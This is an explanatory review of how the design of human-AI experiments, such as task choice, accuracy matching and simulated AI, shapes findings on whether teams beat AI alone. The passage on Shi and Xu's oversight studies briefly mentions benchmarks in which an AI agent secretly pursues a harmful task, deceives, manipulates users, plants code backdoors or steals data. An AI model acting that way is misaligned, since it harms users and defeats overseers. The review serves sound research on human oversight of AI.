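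They argue that publication bias would most likely favour experiments in which combining people and AI helped. That would raise the average, so it can't easily explain a negative one. Their statistical tests found no sign of bias in the complementarity results but did find signs of it in the augmentation results, so the +0.64 may be too high. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a skewed choice of tasks, which could push the average in either direction.

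Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' comments on the article in its *Peer Review Information*. The first version, reviewed in 2023, covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. One referee objected that results from a single programming task with a single AI might not generalise. The editors asked for more recent studies and for the experiments to be repeated on a different task. Vaccaro and colleagues expanded the review to 74 papers but removed the programming experiments instead of repeating them. A milder form of the referee's objection still applies to the final article, since nine in ten of the effects come from decision tasks.

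Another referee remarked that studies tend to focus on tasks where AI performs well. If so, $p$ is higher in the literature than in working life, and the pooled estimate of complementarity is too low for jobs that people still do better than AI. The same referee doubted that average performance was the right outcome to measure. Institutions often keep a person involved to catch rare but disastrous errors, which barely affect an average over ordinary items. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity. Under such a measure, a team that is slightly less accurate than its AI could still be the better choice.

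The inclusion criteria also shaped the sample. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, although some of the most valuable collaborations may be of this kind. They had to exclude studies that did not measure the AI's performance by itself. They note that this omission is common in research on generative AI, which is one reason their data contain so little evidence about such systems. Their search ended only seven months after the release of ChatGPT. A later reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, on feedback to participants, used the same 74 papers, so it adds no evidence about newer systems.

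### Opposite results from one group of consultants

The meta-analysis compares experiments that differ in many ways besides the task. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues instead varied the task within one organisation, using the same AI. They ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, released the results in September 2023 and published them in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). One group worked without AI, another with GPT-4, and a third with GPT-4 and a short introduction to how to write prompts.

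Dell'Acqua and colleagues described AI as having a "jagged frontier" because it may be able to do one task but not another that seems equally hard to people. They designed one assignment to fall inside the frontier and one to fall outside.

For the inside assignment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a fictional company. The 18 parts included generating ideas, analysing the market and writing persuasively. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

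The other 373 consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the details in the interviews, and many consultants relied on its answer and chose the wrong brand as a result.

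This is good evidence that the choice of task can reverse the effect of the same AI on very similar people. It is more limited as evidence about complementarity, because none of the three groups was GPT-4 working alone. The shoe assignment shows augmentation, but GPT-4 might have scored as high without the consultants. On the brand assignment, the teams did worse than the unaided consultants, so they can't have achieved complementarity, however GPT-4 would have scored alone.

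In *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, explains that they carefully selected the brand assignment so that GPT-4 would give a convincing wrong answer, and that such a task was hard to find because GPT-4 was so capable. The 19-point average loss on this task therefore shouldn't be read as the typical loss from using GPT-4 on difficult work. In the break-even formula, the experimenters set the AI's accuracy $a$ close to zero, so the result mostly measures $D$, how often people end up right when the AI is wrong. This design is sensible for showing that professionals can be misled on work close to their own, but it doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases. Dell'Acqua and colleagues list the reliance on a single outside task as a limitation.

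The two assignments differed in kind as well as in GPT-4's competence. The first was mainly a creation task that graders marked for quality, while the second had one correct answer. Graders also rated how coherent and persuasive the second assignment's brand recommendations were, without being told which brand was correct. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, by 18% in one group and 25% in the other. Even their wrong recommendations were more persuasive. If the experimenters had scored only the quality of the argument, the outside assignment would have looked like another success for AI assistance.

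### When a better model changes the result

Whether a task is "inside" or "outside" depends on the model, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that a new release can move a task from one side to the other. GPT-4 was new when they ran their trial, and models can now do much longer tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models did acceptable work half the time on office tasks that take a person three or four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on office tasks that take about a week.

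If a newer model noticed the clue in the interview notes, consultants who followed its advice just as readily would get the right answer. The experiment would then show a benefit from AI instead of harm, even though the consultants' behaviour had not changed. The team might still not achieve complementarity, because a model that almost always solved the case would leave the consultants very little to add.

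The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues originally included experiments, later removed, in which people and GPT-3 wrote web pages more efficiently together than either did alone. GPT-4 had appeared by the time the referees read the paper. One referee suspected, in comments published by Nature Human Behaviour, that the advantage had already gone because the new model could code faster and better than many people.

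In the pooled data, complementarity rose from -0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to -0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, although it might have been expected to fall as AI improved. Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously suggest that researchers had begun to design studies with complementarity in mind. The choice of tasks may also have changed, in which case the trend is weak evidence that people were getting better at working with AI.

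## Matching human and AI accuracy

After choosing a kind of task, researchers can still decide how much human and AI accuracy will differ on it. Many try to match the two, making them about equal.

Researchers match human and AI accuracy in three ways. Some look for a task on which people and an available model happen to score about the same. This leaves the AI's errors at their natural rate, but such tasks are hard to find and become rarer as models improve. Others start with a task on which the model is better and discard items it gets right until its accuracy falls to the human level. This filtering works with almost any task but produces an unnatural mix of items. Finally, researchers can screen whole datasets by running a model on a sample from each and dropping the datasets on which it scores well. Screening doesn't change the items within the remaining datasets, but the study covers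 fewer kinds of work. It also matches accuracy less closely, because it caps the AI's accuracy without controlling the human's.

### Teams that landed between their members

Bansal and colleagues argued for matching after reviewing seven studies of AI explanations. Those studies generally concluded that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. The table shows five of the studies. Where a paper described several experiments, Bansal and colleagues used the one in which human and AI accuracy were closest, so these figures, if anything, understate the usual gap.

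| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, 2019 study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another study | 60.4% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 53% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen in surgery (ranking score, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
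| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The last column shows the team's improvement over people divided by the AI's lead over people. Every team closed more than half of that gap, but none closed all of it.

A team can land between its members without any skill at judging advice. Suppose someone who is right on a share $h$ of items copies the AI, which is right on a share $a$, on a random fraction $t$ of them. Their expected accuracy is

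$$(1-t)h + ta$$

which always lies between $h$ and $a$. When the AI is far ahead, even random copying produces a large improvement over people alone.

The study in the table's first row came close to this. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge 20 hotel reviews each. The AI, a simple classifier, was right on 87% of the study's 320 reviews. Workers who saw only its verdict scored 61.9%, those who also saw a statement of its accuracy scored 74.6%, and those who saw the verdict with influential words highlighted scored 72.5%.

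The workers who saw highlighted words followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews. If they had followed it equally often but regardless of whether it was right, they would have scored 71.2%, only about a point less than they did, so nearly all the benefit of the advice came from following a classifier that was more accurate than they were. Because each review had only two possible answers, the published figures imply that they followed the classifier on about 79% of the reviews it got right and 74% of those it got wrong.

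Matching human and AI accuracy removes this benefit, because when $h = a$ the expression above equals $h$ for any $t$. An improvement must then come from something other than random copying, most plausibly from people recognising when the AI is right.

The more familiar argument for matching is that no team can show a gain where none is possible. On the fake reviews, a real team could probably have gained almost nothing. People were right about half the time, no better than guessing, so by chance they would be right on about half of the classifier's errors. That gives a theoretical room for gain of 6.6 points, but a team could not tell which guesses were right. Bansal and colleagues add a practical reason to study comparable partners, which is that organisations have more incentive to use a team when neither member is clearly better.

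### The beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues used three text tasks. In two, crowd workers judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI for each task was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with extra training for that task.

Before the main experiment, 50 workers per task answered without help. They were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues then picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of each set, with equal rates of false positives and false negatives. They kept only reviews with a clear sentiment, because accuracy means little when the correct answer is debatable. The LSAT task used 20 questions from a preparation book. The AI was right on 65%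 of them and the pilot workers on 67%.

The pay also encouraged workers to beat the AI. They earned five cents for each correct review, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Someone who copied the AI on every review would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The LSAT bonuses had lower thresholds of 30%, 50% and 85%, so someone who copied the AI would score 65% and still earn the middle one. In all three tasks, workers learned after each item whether they had been right.

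About 100 people took part in each condition of the main experiment. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. People given the same information on the other two tasks also achieved complementarity, with relative accuracy gains over people alone of 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions.

Would the beer team still have beaten its AI on reviews that nobody had filtered? That depends on how accurate the AI was on such reviews, and Bansal and colleagues report only the 84%. Their result does narrow down the break-even accuracy. With $C$ and $D$ again standing for the team's accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong, a team score of 0.89 requires $0.84C + 0.16D = 0.89$, and combining this with the break-even formula gives

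$$\text{break-even accuracy} = \frac{0.84D}{D - 0.05}$$

| Team accuracy where the AI is wrong ($D$) | Team accuracy where the AI is right ($C$) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The break-even accuracy is at least 0.88 in every case, so the same behaviour would have beaten an AI a few points more accurate than the one in the experiment. Whether it would beat a still more accurate AI depends on $D$. Against an AI that is right on 95% of unfiltered reviews, the team would win only if $D$ were below about 0.43. Correcting more errors lowers the break-even point because the team's score is fixed at 0.89. A team that corrected more of the AI's errors must also have overturned more of its correct answers, and a better AI gives more correct answers.

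### Errors in the match

In the pilot, people scored 87% on beer reviews, three points above the AI. In the main experiment, people scored 82%, two points below it. Chance differences between workers are unlikely to explain this five-point drop. Individual scores in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 9 points. If the pilot scores varied as much, the difference between groups of 50 and 100 people would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

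The filtering may be part of the explanation. Reviews that mislead a classifier tend to mislead people too, so a set selected to include more AI errors is probably harder for people than the reviews it came from. Removing unclear reviews should have made the set easier, and it is impossible to predict which effect will be larger.

The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion for the beer reviews, because 89% is higher than either estimate of human accuracy. It could have changed the conclusion for the book reviews, where the relative improvement of 2.2% is about two percentage points, and a baseline that was off by five points would have hidden or reversed it. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring unassisted people again in the main experiment. A pilot is good enough for choosing items, but it can't replace a group of unassisted people working on the final set.

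Human accuracy can differ by much more than five points between studies. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both used 106 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary assignment and may also be secretly pursuing a harmful one. Both recruited online raters through the same company and used the raters' most common answer for each transcript. That answer was right on 42.2% of the 64 transcripts that Xu and colleagues used for testing, and on 61.0% of nearly the full set in Shi and colleagues' later study. A model with 60% accuracy would have done far better than the raters in the first study but only about as well as those in the second.

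Data processing problems can also disturb a match. Shi and colleagues found that some old ratings had been included in their unassisted condition by mistake. On one dataset, this gave each question about seven unassisted answers, compared with about three in the assisted conditions. A larger group's vote is more accurate, so people without AI looked better than they were, and the apparent effect of assistance changed sign. On another dataset, their software had rejected 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of the answers in one assisted condition. They corrected both problems before reporting their results.

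### Equal accuracy, unequal room

Matching fixes the accuracy gap at about zero, but the room for gain still depends on two other things. If the human and the AI are both right on a share $h$ of items and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{room for gain} = h(1-h)(1-\rho)$$

The lower the accuracy at which a human and an AI are matched, the more room they have to improve on what either achieves alone. With an error correlation of 0.3, a pair matched at 95% has 3.3 points of room for improvement, a pair matched at 84% has 9.4, and a pair matched at 65% has 15.9. An experimenter who wants to find complementarity can therefore improve the odds by matching accuracy on hard items. The relative gains that Bansal and colleagues found fit this pattern, since the LSAT questions were much harder than the reviews.

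The error correlation explains why an AI can help more on one task than on another even when it is equally accurate on both. The AI was right on 84% of both the beer and the book reviews, but the book reviews included few items that people often got wrong and the AI got right, so its advice was less useful there. Participants seem to have noticed. Among those whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI on book reviews, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues concluded that "comparable accuracy does not guarantee complementary partners".

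Matching human and AI accuracy at a low level can overstate the room for gain on questions with two possible answers. If two people answer by tossing separate coins, each is right half the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time. That leaves 25 percentage points of room, but no rule for choosing between their answers could capture any of it, because each is right only by luck. So when a study reports a large room for gain on yes-or-no items that both the human and the AI find very hard, part of that room may not be usable.

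### Recent tests with stronger models

Shi and colleagues matched human and AI accuracy by screening datasets. They wanted tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems and reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks. A dataset had to be relevant, realistic, available and reliably labelled, and a screening model had to score below 70% on a sample of 100 to 200 items. They most often rejected a dataset because the model scored too high. For example, it scored 95.8% at detecting hidden backdoors in computer code.

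On the eight remaining datasets, human and AI accuracy were close on average. Groups of three unassisted people, scored by their most common answer, were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the group or the model had it would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than the model alone.

Shi and colleagues then tried to capture that gain with routing rules, which use confidence to decide whose answer to keep. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. They picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which favors the rules, yet the results still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. When they pooled all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%. Choosing perfectly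 between the two sources' answers would have raised it to 79.1%.

The average match conceals large gaps on individual datasets. On questions about bias and fairness, people scored 37.9% and Sonnet 84.5%. On judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, people led by 84.7% to 78.3%. Only a few of the eight datasets were really level, and two of those had very different results:

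| Dataset | People | Sonnet | Best routing rule | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS (factual questions answered by searching) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Liar's Bench (is the AI's last message deceptive?) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 61.5% |

Routing captured half of the possible gain on FACTS, but about one point of nearly 15 on Liar's Bench. Guessing probably explains some of this difference. FACTS questions require a written answer, so a correct answer is rarely a guess. Liar's Bench questions are yes-or-no, and neither humans nor the AI did better than chance. The human score on FACTS also depended on having three people per question. Individuals were right only 71.2% of the time, so a study with one person per question would have found a ten-point gap between human and AI accuracy instead of a match.

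Xu and colleagues, by contrast, did not match human and AI accuracy. They deliberately chose datasets on which there was evidence that AI beat ordinary people, though they dropped one from the routing tests because their model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scored 98.3% on it. Their best routing rule gained only 0.4 of a possible 8.9 points.

The two studies differ in their models, items and raters, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. Still, the matched datasets offered about four points more room for improvement, and routing rules achieved little of the possible improvement in either study. Matching makes complementarity possible, but a person or system still has to recognise which answer to trust.

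In the study by Xu and colleagues, people and the AI were nearly equal in accuracy on the 122 low-confidence items, which is closer to a match that an organisation could use. The best rule gained 4.1 points on these items, or five more correct answers. On the full test set of 952 items, five more correct answers would be a gain of about half a point, close to what Xu and colleagues found.

An AI's confidence is available before anyone knows the right answer, so a company could send the cases its AI is uncertain about to people and handle the rest automatically. Selecting by correctness requires knowing the answers already, so nobody could set up a workflow that removes surplus correct cases to bring the AI's accuracy down to 84% on the cases people see.

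### How filtering and screening bias the result

The most direct bias from filtering is that it overrepresents the AI's errors in the sample. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of reviews. Finding eight errors takes about 160 reviews, and the AI gets the other 152 right. A designer who wants 84% accuracy on 50 reviews keeps all eight errors and discards 110 of the correct answers. The team's ability to correct errors would affect 5% of reviews in ordinary use but affects 16% in the experiment, so the same skill adds more than three times as much to the team's accuracy.

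The sample also contains few errors in absolute terms. Each review task in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues had eight AI errors, and the LSAT task had seven. With hundreds of participants, researchers can measure precisely how people respond to those particular errors, but not how they would respond to others. Replacing one of the eight reviews could change $D$ by as much as 12.5 points.

Filtering can make an AI's stated confidence misleading too. Suppose the AI in the example above reports 95% confidence on every review and is right on 95% of them before filtering. After filtering, it still reports 95% but is right on only 84%. A participant who trusted the stated confidence would rely on the AI too much because of how the reviews were selected. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted their AI's confidence on a separate set of reviews, so it may not have been accurate on the reviews they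 selected. The confidence was still useful for ranking those reviews, since seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the less confident half.

Removing ambiguous items is harder to judge. Removing them makes the experiment easier to score and is especially valuable when designers are looking for AI errors, because that search also turns up errors in the answer key. If an AI is right on 95% of two-option items and the key is wrong on 2%, more than a quarter of the AI's apparent errors are mistakes in the key. People who answered those items correctly would be scored as failing to correct the AI. Shi and colleagues came across an apparent case. Raters seemed to have relied too much on a model's verdict that an agent's behaviour was suspicious, but the transcript did contain the data theft the model described.

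Real work, however, includes ambiguous cases, such as customer reviews that are half praise and half complaint, or patients whose symptoms fit two diagnoses. Excluding such cases from a study could make a human-AI team look better, because people can spot an AI's mistake more easily in a clear text, or worse, if people's judgement is most useful in unclear cases. Researchers can't tell which from a study that leaves them out.

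Screening whole datasets avoids most of these distortions within each dataset, but it limits what the results cover. Shi and colleagues can't say whether people add anything to an AI's detection of backdoors, because their rule removed that task. The rule is also noisy, since a model whose true accuracy on a dataset is 73% will score below 70% on a sample of 150 items about one time in five. The limit also didn't apply to the models that Shi and colleagues later tested, and on five of the eight datasets at least one of their two main models scored above 70%. On FACTS, the tested models could search the web, which probably raised their accuracy.

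A match also holds only for the model used to select the items. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure Shi and colleagues measured between their two models. If a designer discards items that the first model gets right until its accuracy falls to 60%, the second will score about 72% on the remaining items. The second model leads by 12 points, although the two are equally accurate on the full set, because the designer kept all the items the first model got wrong.

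Replacing a model with a better one can end the match between human and AI accuracy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people slightly outscored GPT-5-mini on only one dataset, Hidden Agenda, which contains conversations in which an assistant may be manipulating the user. Shi and colleagues later ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 60 of these conversations. It was right on 58 (96.7%), while people scored 78.7%. Even choosing perfectly between the human and model answers would have corrected at most two more conversations than using the model alone.

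If researchers apply the same 70% limit every year, they will replace tasks that models now do well with harder ones. The AI's accuracy in published studies will then stay roughly constant even as models improve, and the room for gain may too. So even if studies keep reporting ample room for gain, that would not show that people remain equally useful across a fixed set of tasks.

### When matching is justified

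Matching suits experiments about how people use advice. It also helps explain why two of the studies above seem to conflict. Lai and Tan found that highlighting influential words raised accuracy by more than ten points over showing the verdict alone, while Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from similar highlighting. The results differ partly because Bansal and colleagues' baseline already displayed the AI's confidence, and partly because the gap between human and AI accuracy was different. In both studies, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice. That raises accuracy a lot when the AI is right 87% of the time and people are guessing, but when the two are equally accurate, it helps little unless people accept the right advice.

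Lai and Tan's control condition supports this reading. People followed the classifier on 73.4% of reviews when random words were highlighted, significantly more often than with no highlights, and on 78.7% when the highlights were real. When the AI is much more accurate than people, even a meaningless explanation would improve their accuracy if it made them follow the AI more often. A matched design is therefore a better test of whether explanations help people notice errors. The unmatched design is more informative for a manager who has an AI much more accurate than the staff, can't let it decide alone, and wants to know how close an explanation will bring staff to its accuracy.

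Matching is also reasonable for showing that complementarity can happen, or for testing a new routing rule, which would have almost no room to improve on the more accurate party if the gap were wide. A failure with matched accuracy is then stronger evidence against the rule, as long as the study is large enough and human and AI errors don't overlap too much. Sometimes no adjustment is needed because the people and the AI that an organisation plans to use are already about equally accurate on its cases.

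Complementarity found under matching may not generalize beyond the tasks and AI tested. The beer result, for example, comes from clear reviews, 84% of which the AI classified correctly, and may not hold for unfiltered reviews or a newer AI. Matching is also the wrong design for estimating how often human-AI teams achieve complementarity, because it removes one of the main reasons they fail, a difference in accuracy between human and AI.

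Designers also need to set their filters before they see how the teams perform, or they can keep dropping items or datasets until a gain appears. Shi and colleagues withdrew two datasets after admitting them, one because it was unrealistic and slow to rate and the other because it largely duplicated another dataset. They disclosed both withdrawals, explaining that removing datasets afterwards is "exactly the manoeuvre that makes complementarity results unreproducible".

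## Setting the AI's accuracy by hand

Filtering items until a model's accuracy matches people's takes a lot of work, and switching to a new model can undo the match. Experimenters can avoid both problems by writing the AI's answers themselves. This is called the "Wizard of Oz" method, because a person behind the scenes decides what the machine appears to do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice, and seven of them used a simulated AI.

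### Why and how experimenters simulate an AI

The main attraction of simulating an AI is control over its behaviour. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that researchers can fully control the behaviour they want to study without building a model. It also warns that an unrealistic simulation can invalidate the results.

Simulation also lets researchers show every participant the same number of errors. If a real model is right on 75% of items and each participant sees 20 items drawn at random, one person might see two errors and another nine, and they would probably trust the model differently as a result. A script can show everyone exactly five errors. This consistency matters most in short sessions, where participants have only a few items by which to judge the AI.

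A simulated AI can also stand in for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) describes an experiment in which five customer-support professionals played a chat agent for booking flights and hotels. The experimenters hired them because they wanted an agent good enough for the results to still apply as models improved. However, any mistakes the agent made were human mistakes.

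In most simulations, the experimenter prepares an answer for each item and fixes how many of those answers will be wrong. A compromise is to train a real model until it reaches the accuracy the experimenter wants. This takes more effort, but the errors then come from a real model.

### One simulated AI, three tasks

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people use an AI better when they know where it tends to fail. They recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Each worker labelled 30 items in about 15 minutes. One group worked without AI. Another read in an introduction that the AI was 90% accurate, then saw its answers. The third group saw the same introduction and answers, plus a warning on ten of the items that gave the AI's accuracy on items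 of that type.

The AI's real accuracy was 73.3%. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items (95%), but only two of five items from one weak group (40%) and one of five from another (20%). In the review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | People with AI and warnings |
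|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (2 options) | 56% | 73.3% | No significant change | About 70% |
| Satellite images (10 options) | About 90% | 73.3% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Birds (10 options) | Between the other two tasks | 73.3% | No significant change | About 8 points above people alone |

The gains in the last column are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, which run from 6 to 22 points for reviews and from 0 to 16 for birds.

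The AI's accuracy was set at 73.3% on all three tasks, but unaided human accuracy varied. The AI was about 17 points better than people on reviews and about 17 points worse on satellite images, with human accuracy on birds in between. Only the bird task showed complementarity, and only with the warnings. Yet people given the warnings outperformed unaided people by more on reviews (14 points) than on birds (8 points). The review gain didn't produce complementarity because unaided people were so far below the AI. The role of this gap is visible because Cabrera and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with different levels of human accuracy. An experimenter who ran only one of the three could easily have mistaken the effect of the accuracy gap for an effect of the warnings.

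The bird result is also statistically fragile. It compares groups of 25 and 22 people, and its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The gap between 90% and 73.3% came from the need to keep the session short. Cabrera and colleagues wanted an AI that people would plausibly choose to use, but also enough items from its weak groups to study. If the AI were 90% accurate overall, with the same accuracy within each group, the two weak groups would make up about 8% of items, and showing ten of them would take 130 items and over an hour. The experiment made them a third of the items instead. It therefore exaggerates how much the warnings would help in ordinary use, unless someone reweights the results to match the mix of items seen in deployment.

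Each review in the review task had only two possible answers, so if an AI is right 20% of the time on some group of reviews, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer whenever a warning appeared would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews. The workers didn't do this, and their accuracy on the weak groups was no better with warnings than without. Still, an experimenter who sets the AI's accuracy below chance on a two-option task makes it possible to achieve complementarity without any knowledge of the task.

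### Where the errors fall

Setting an AI's accuracy fixes how many errors it makes but not which items it gets wrong. Suppose a person is right on 75% of items and a simulated AI on 80%. If the experimenter scatters the AI's errors at random, they are independent of the person's, and the person alone is right on $0.75 \times 0.20 = 15\%$ of items. But working models tend to fail where people do. With an error correlation of 0.4, the share falls by almost half:

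$$W = 0.15 - 0.4\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.80 \times 0.20} \approx 0.08$$

To see what this does to a team, we also need to know how people respond to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this with two rates. The hit rate (HR) is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is how often they adopt it when it is wrong and they are right. If the team always fails when both members are wrong, its advantage over the AI is

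$$T - a = W(1-\text{FAR}) - R(1-\text{HR})$$

where $R$ is again the share of items that only the AI gets right. The table assumes that people adopt half of the good advice and a fifth of the bad.

| Where the AI's errors fall | Error correlation | Only the human right | Only the AI right | Team accuracy | Against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on items the human gets right | -0.29 | 20% | 25% | 83.5% | +3.5 points |
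| At random | 0 | 15% | 20% | 82.0% | +2.0 points |
| Roughly as a working model's do | 0.40 | 8% | 13% | 79.9% | -0.1 points |
| Only on items the human gets wrong | 0.87 | 0% | 5% | 77.5% | -2.5 points |

The human, the AI's accuracy and the use of advice are the same in every row. The experimenter can eliminate complementarity just by changing which items the AI gets wrong. The overlap has such a large effect because it removes the same number of items from both middle columns. The human's contribution is the smaller of the two, so it loses a larger fraction.

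Placing the AI's errors at random makes complementarity easier to find than it would be with most working models. In the knee-scan study, for example, the simulated AI's errors were almost independent of the radiologists'.

Some experimenters choose more carefully which cases the AI gets wrong. Cabrera and colleagues used the errors of a published model to choose the groups of satellite images on which their AI did poorly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for trauma teams with participants certified in advanced trauma care. To make the AI's mistakes look realistic, it placed them on treatments that were borderline according to a statistical model. Clinicians are probably less certain about these treatments too, which would raise the correlation between their errors and the AI's and make complementarity harder to find. Placing the errors this way should also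 make the experiment a better guide to working with a real model.

Letting designers choose the errors by intuition is riskier. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) asked ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in a project, to imitate an AI that recognises cooking ingredients on a kitchen counter. The students watched a video of 12 ingredients and chose a right or wrong label for each, aiming first for 50% accuracy and then for 70%. They averaged 59% when aiming for 50%, and 69% when aiming for 70%.

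The students mostly gave the AI errors that a person might make. They often confused similar ingredients but hardly ever made absurd mistakes, which felt unnatural to them. They also made the AI fail where they were unsure themselves. They gave coconut oil a wrong label 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, and one student explained that they had never used it. An experiment built on such errors could understate complementarity, because participants would share many of the designer's blind spots and plausible mistakes are harder to notice. The study is small, and Jansen and Colombo treat its findings as preliminary.

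Errors on easy items might also change how willing people are to use the AI at all. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

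Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected a tool that fails at easy things to put people off. They suggest that both patterns were simple enough to learn, since the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. The experiment measured demand for the tool and did not test how well people performed with it, so it doesn't contradict the table above. People may be equally willing to use two AIs with different error patterns and still be much better at correcting one of them.

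### What participants hear about the accuracy

Experimenters who script an AI's answers must also decide what to say about its accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) separated the stated accuracy from the accuracy people experience. Participants read about two people on a speed date and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 of the 40 dates, a screen showed how accurate they and the model had been.

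In the first experiment, 1,994 participants all saw the same predictions, which were right on 80% of the first 20 dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. These statements were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and picked dates on which all four made the same predictions.

Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who read 60% or 70%, or who saw no accuracy figure. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback screen and 1.4% afterwards, when the effect was still statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

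Two further experiments varied the accuracy people experienced. When the model had been right on all of the first 20 dates, stated accuracy still mattered after the feedback. When it had been right on only 55%, people who had read that it was 60% accurate did not differ significantly from those who had read 90%. The wider contrast between 50% and 90% still had an effect. The third experiment gave everyone the same predictions in the second half, and people followed the model more if it had been more accurate in the first half. So feedback on a few dozen items can weaken the effect of a misleading claim about accuracy, but may not remove it.

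Telling people that an AI has low accuracy can still make them rely on it more. In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiments, workers followed the classifier more when told its accuracy was 50% than when told nothing about its accuracy. With two possible answers, 50% is no better than chance. Presenting the 50% as a frequency (the number correct out of a total) removed nearly all of this effect.

Whether overstating the AI's accuracy helps or harms the team depends mainly on how accurate the AI is compared with the people. Overstatement helps when the AI is much better, because people rely more on its answers, but when the AI is worse, they may abandon correct answers of their own. Both effects could have occurred in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who described a 73.3% accurate AI as 90% accurate. People who saw its answers without warnings were worse at telling the two woodpeckers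 apart than people with no AI.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that the overstatement shouldn't affect their comparison of the two groups with AI, because both read the same figure. This is only partly convincing, because the warnings told one group that the AI was right on just 40% or 20% of certain items, which corrected much of the false impression for that group alone. Some of the warnings' benefit may therefore have come from correcting the experimenters' own overstatement, and the warnings might help less when the AI is described honestly.

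### How often the AI is wrong

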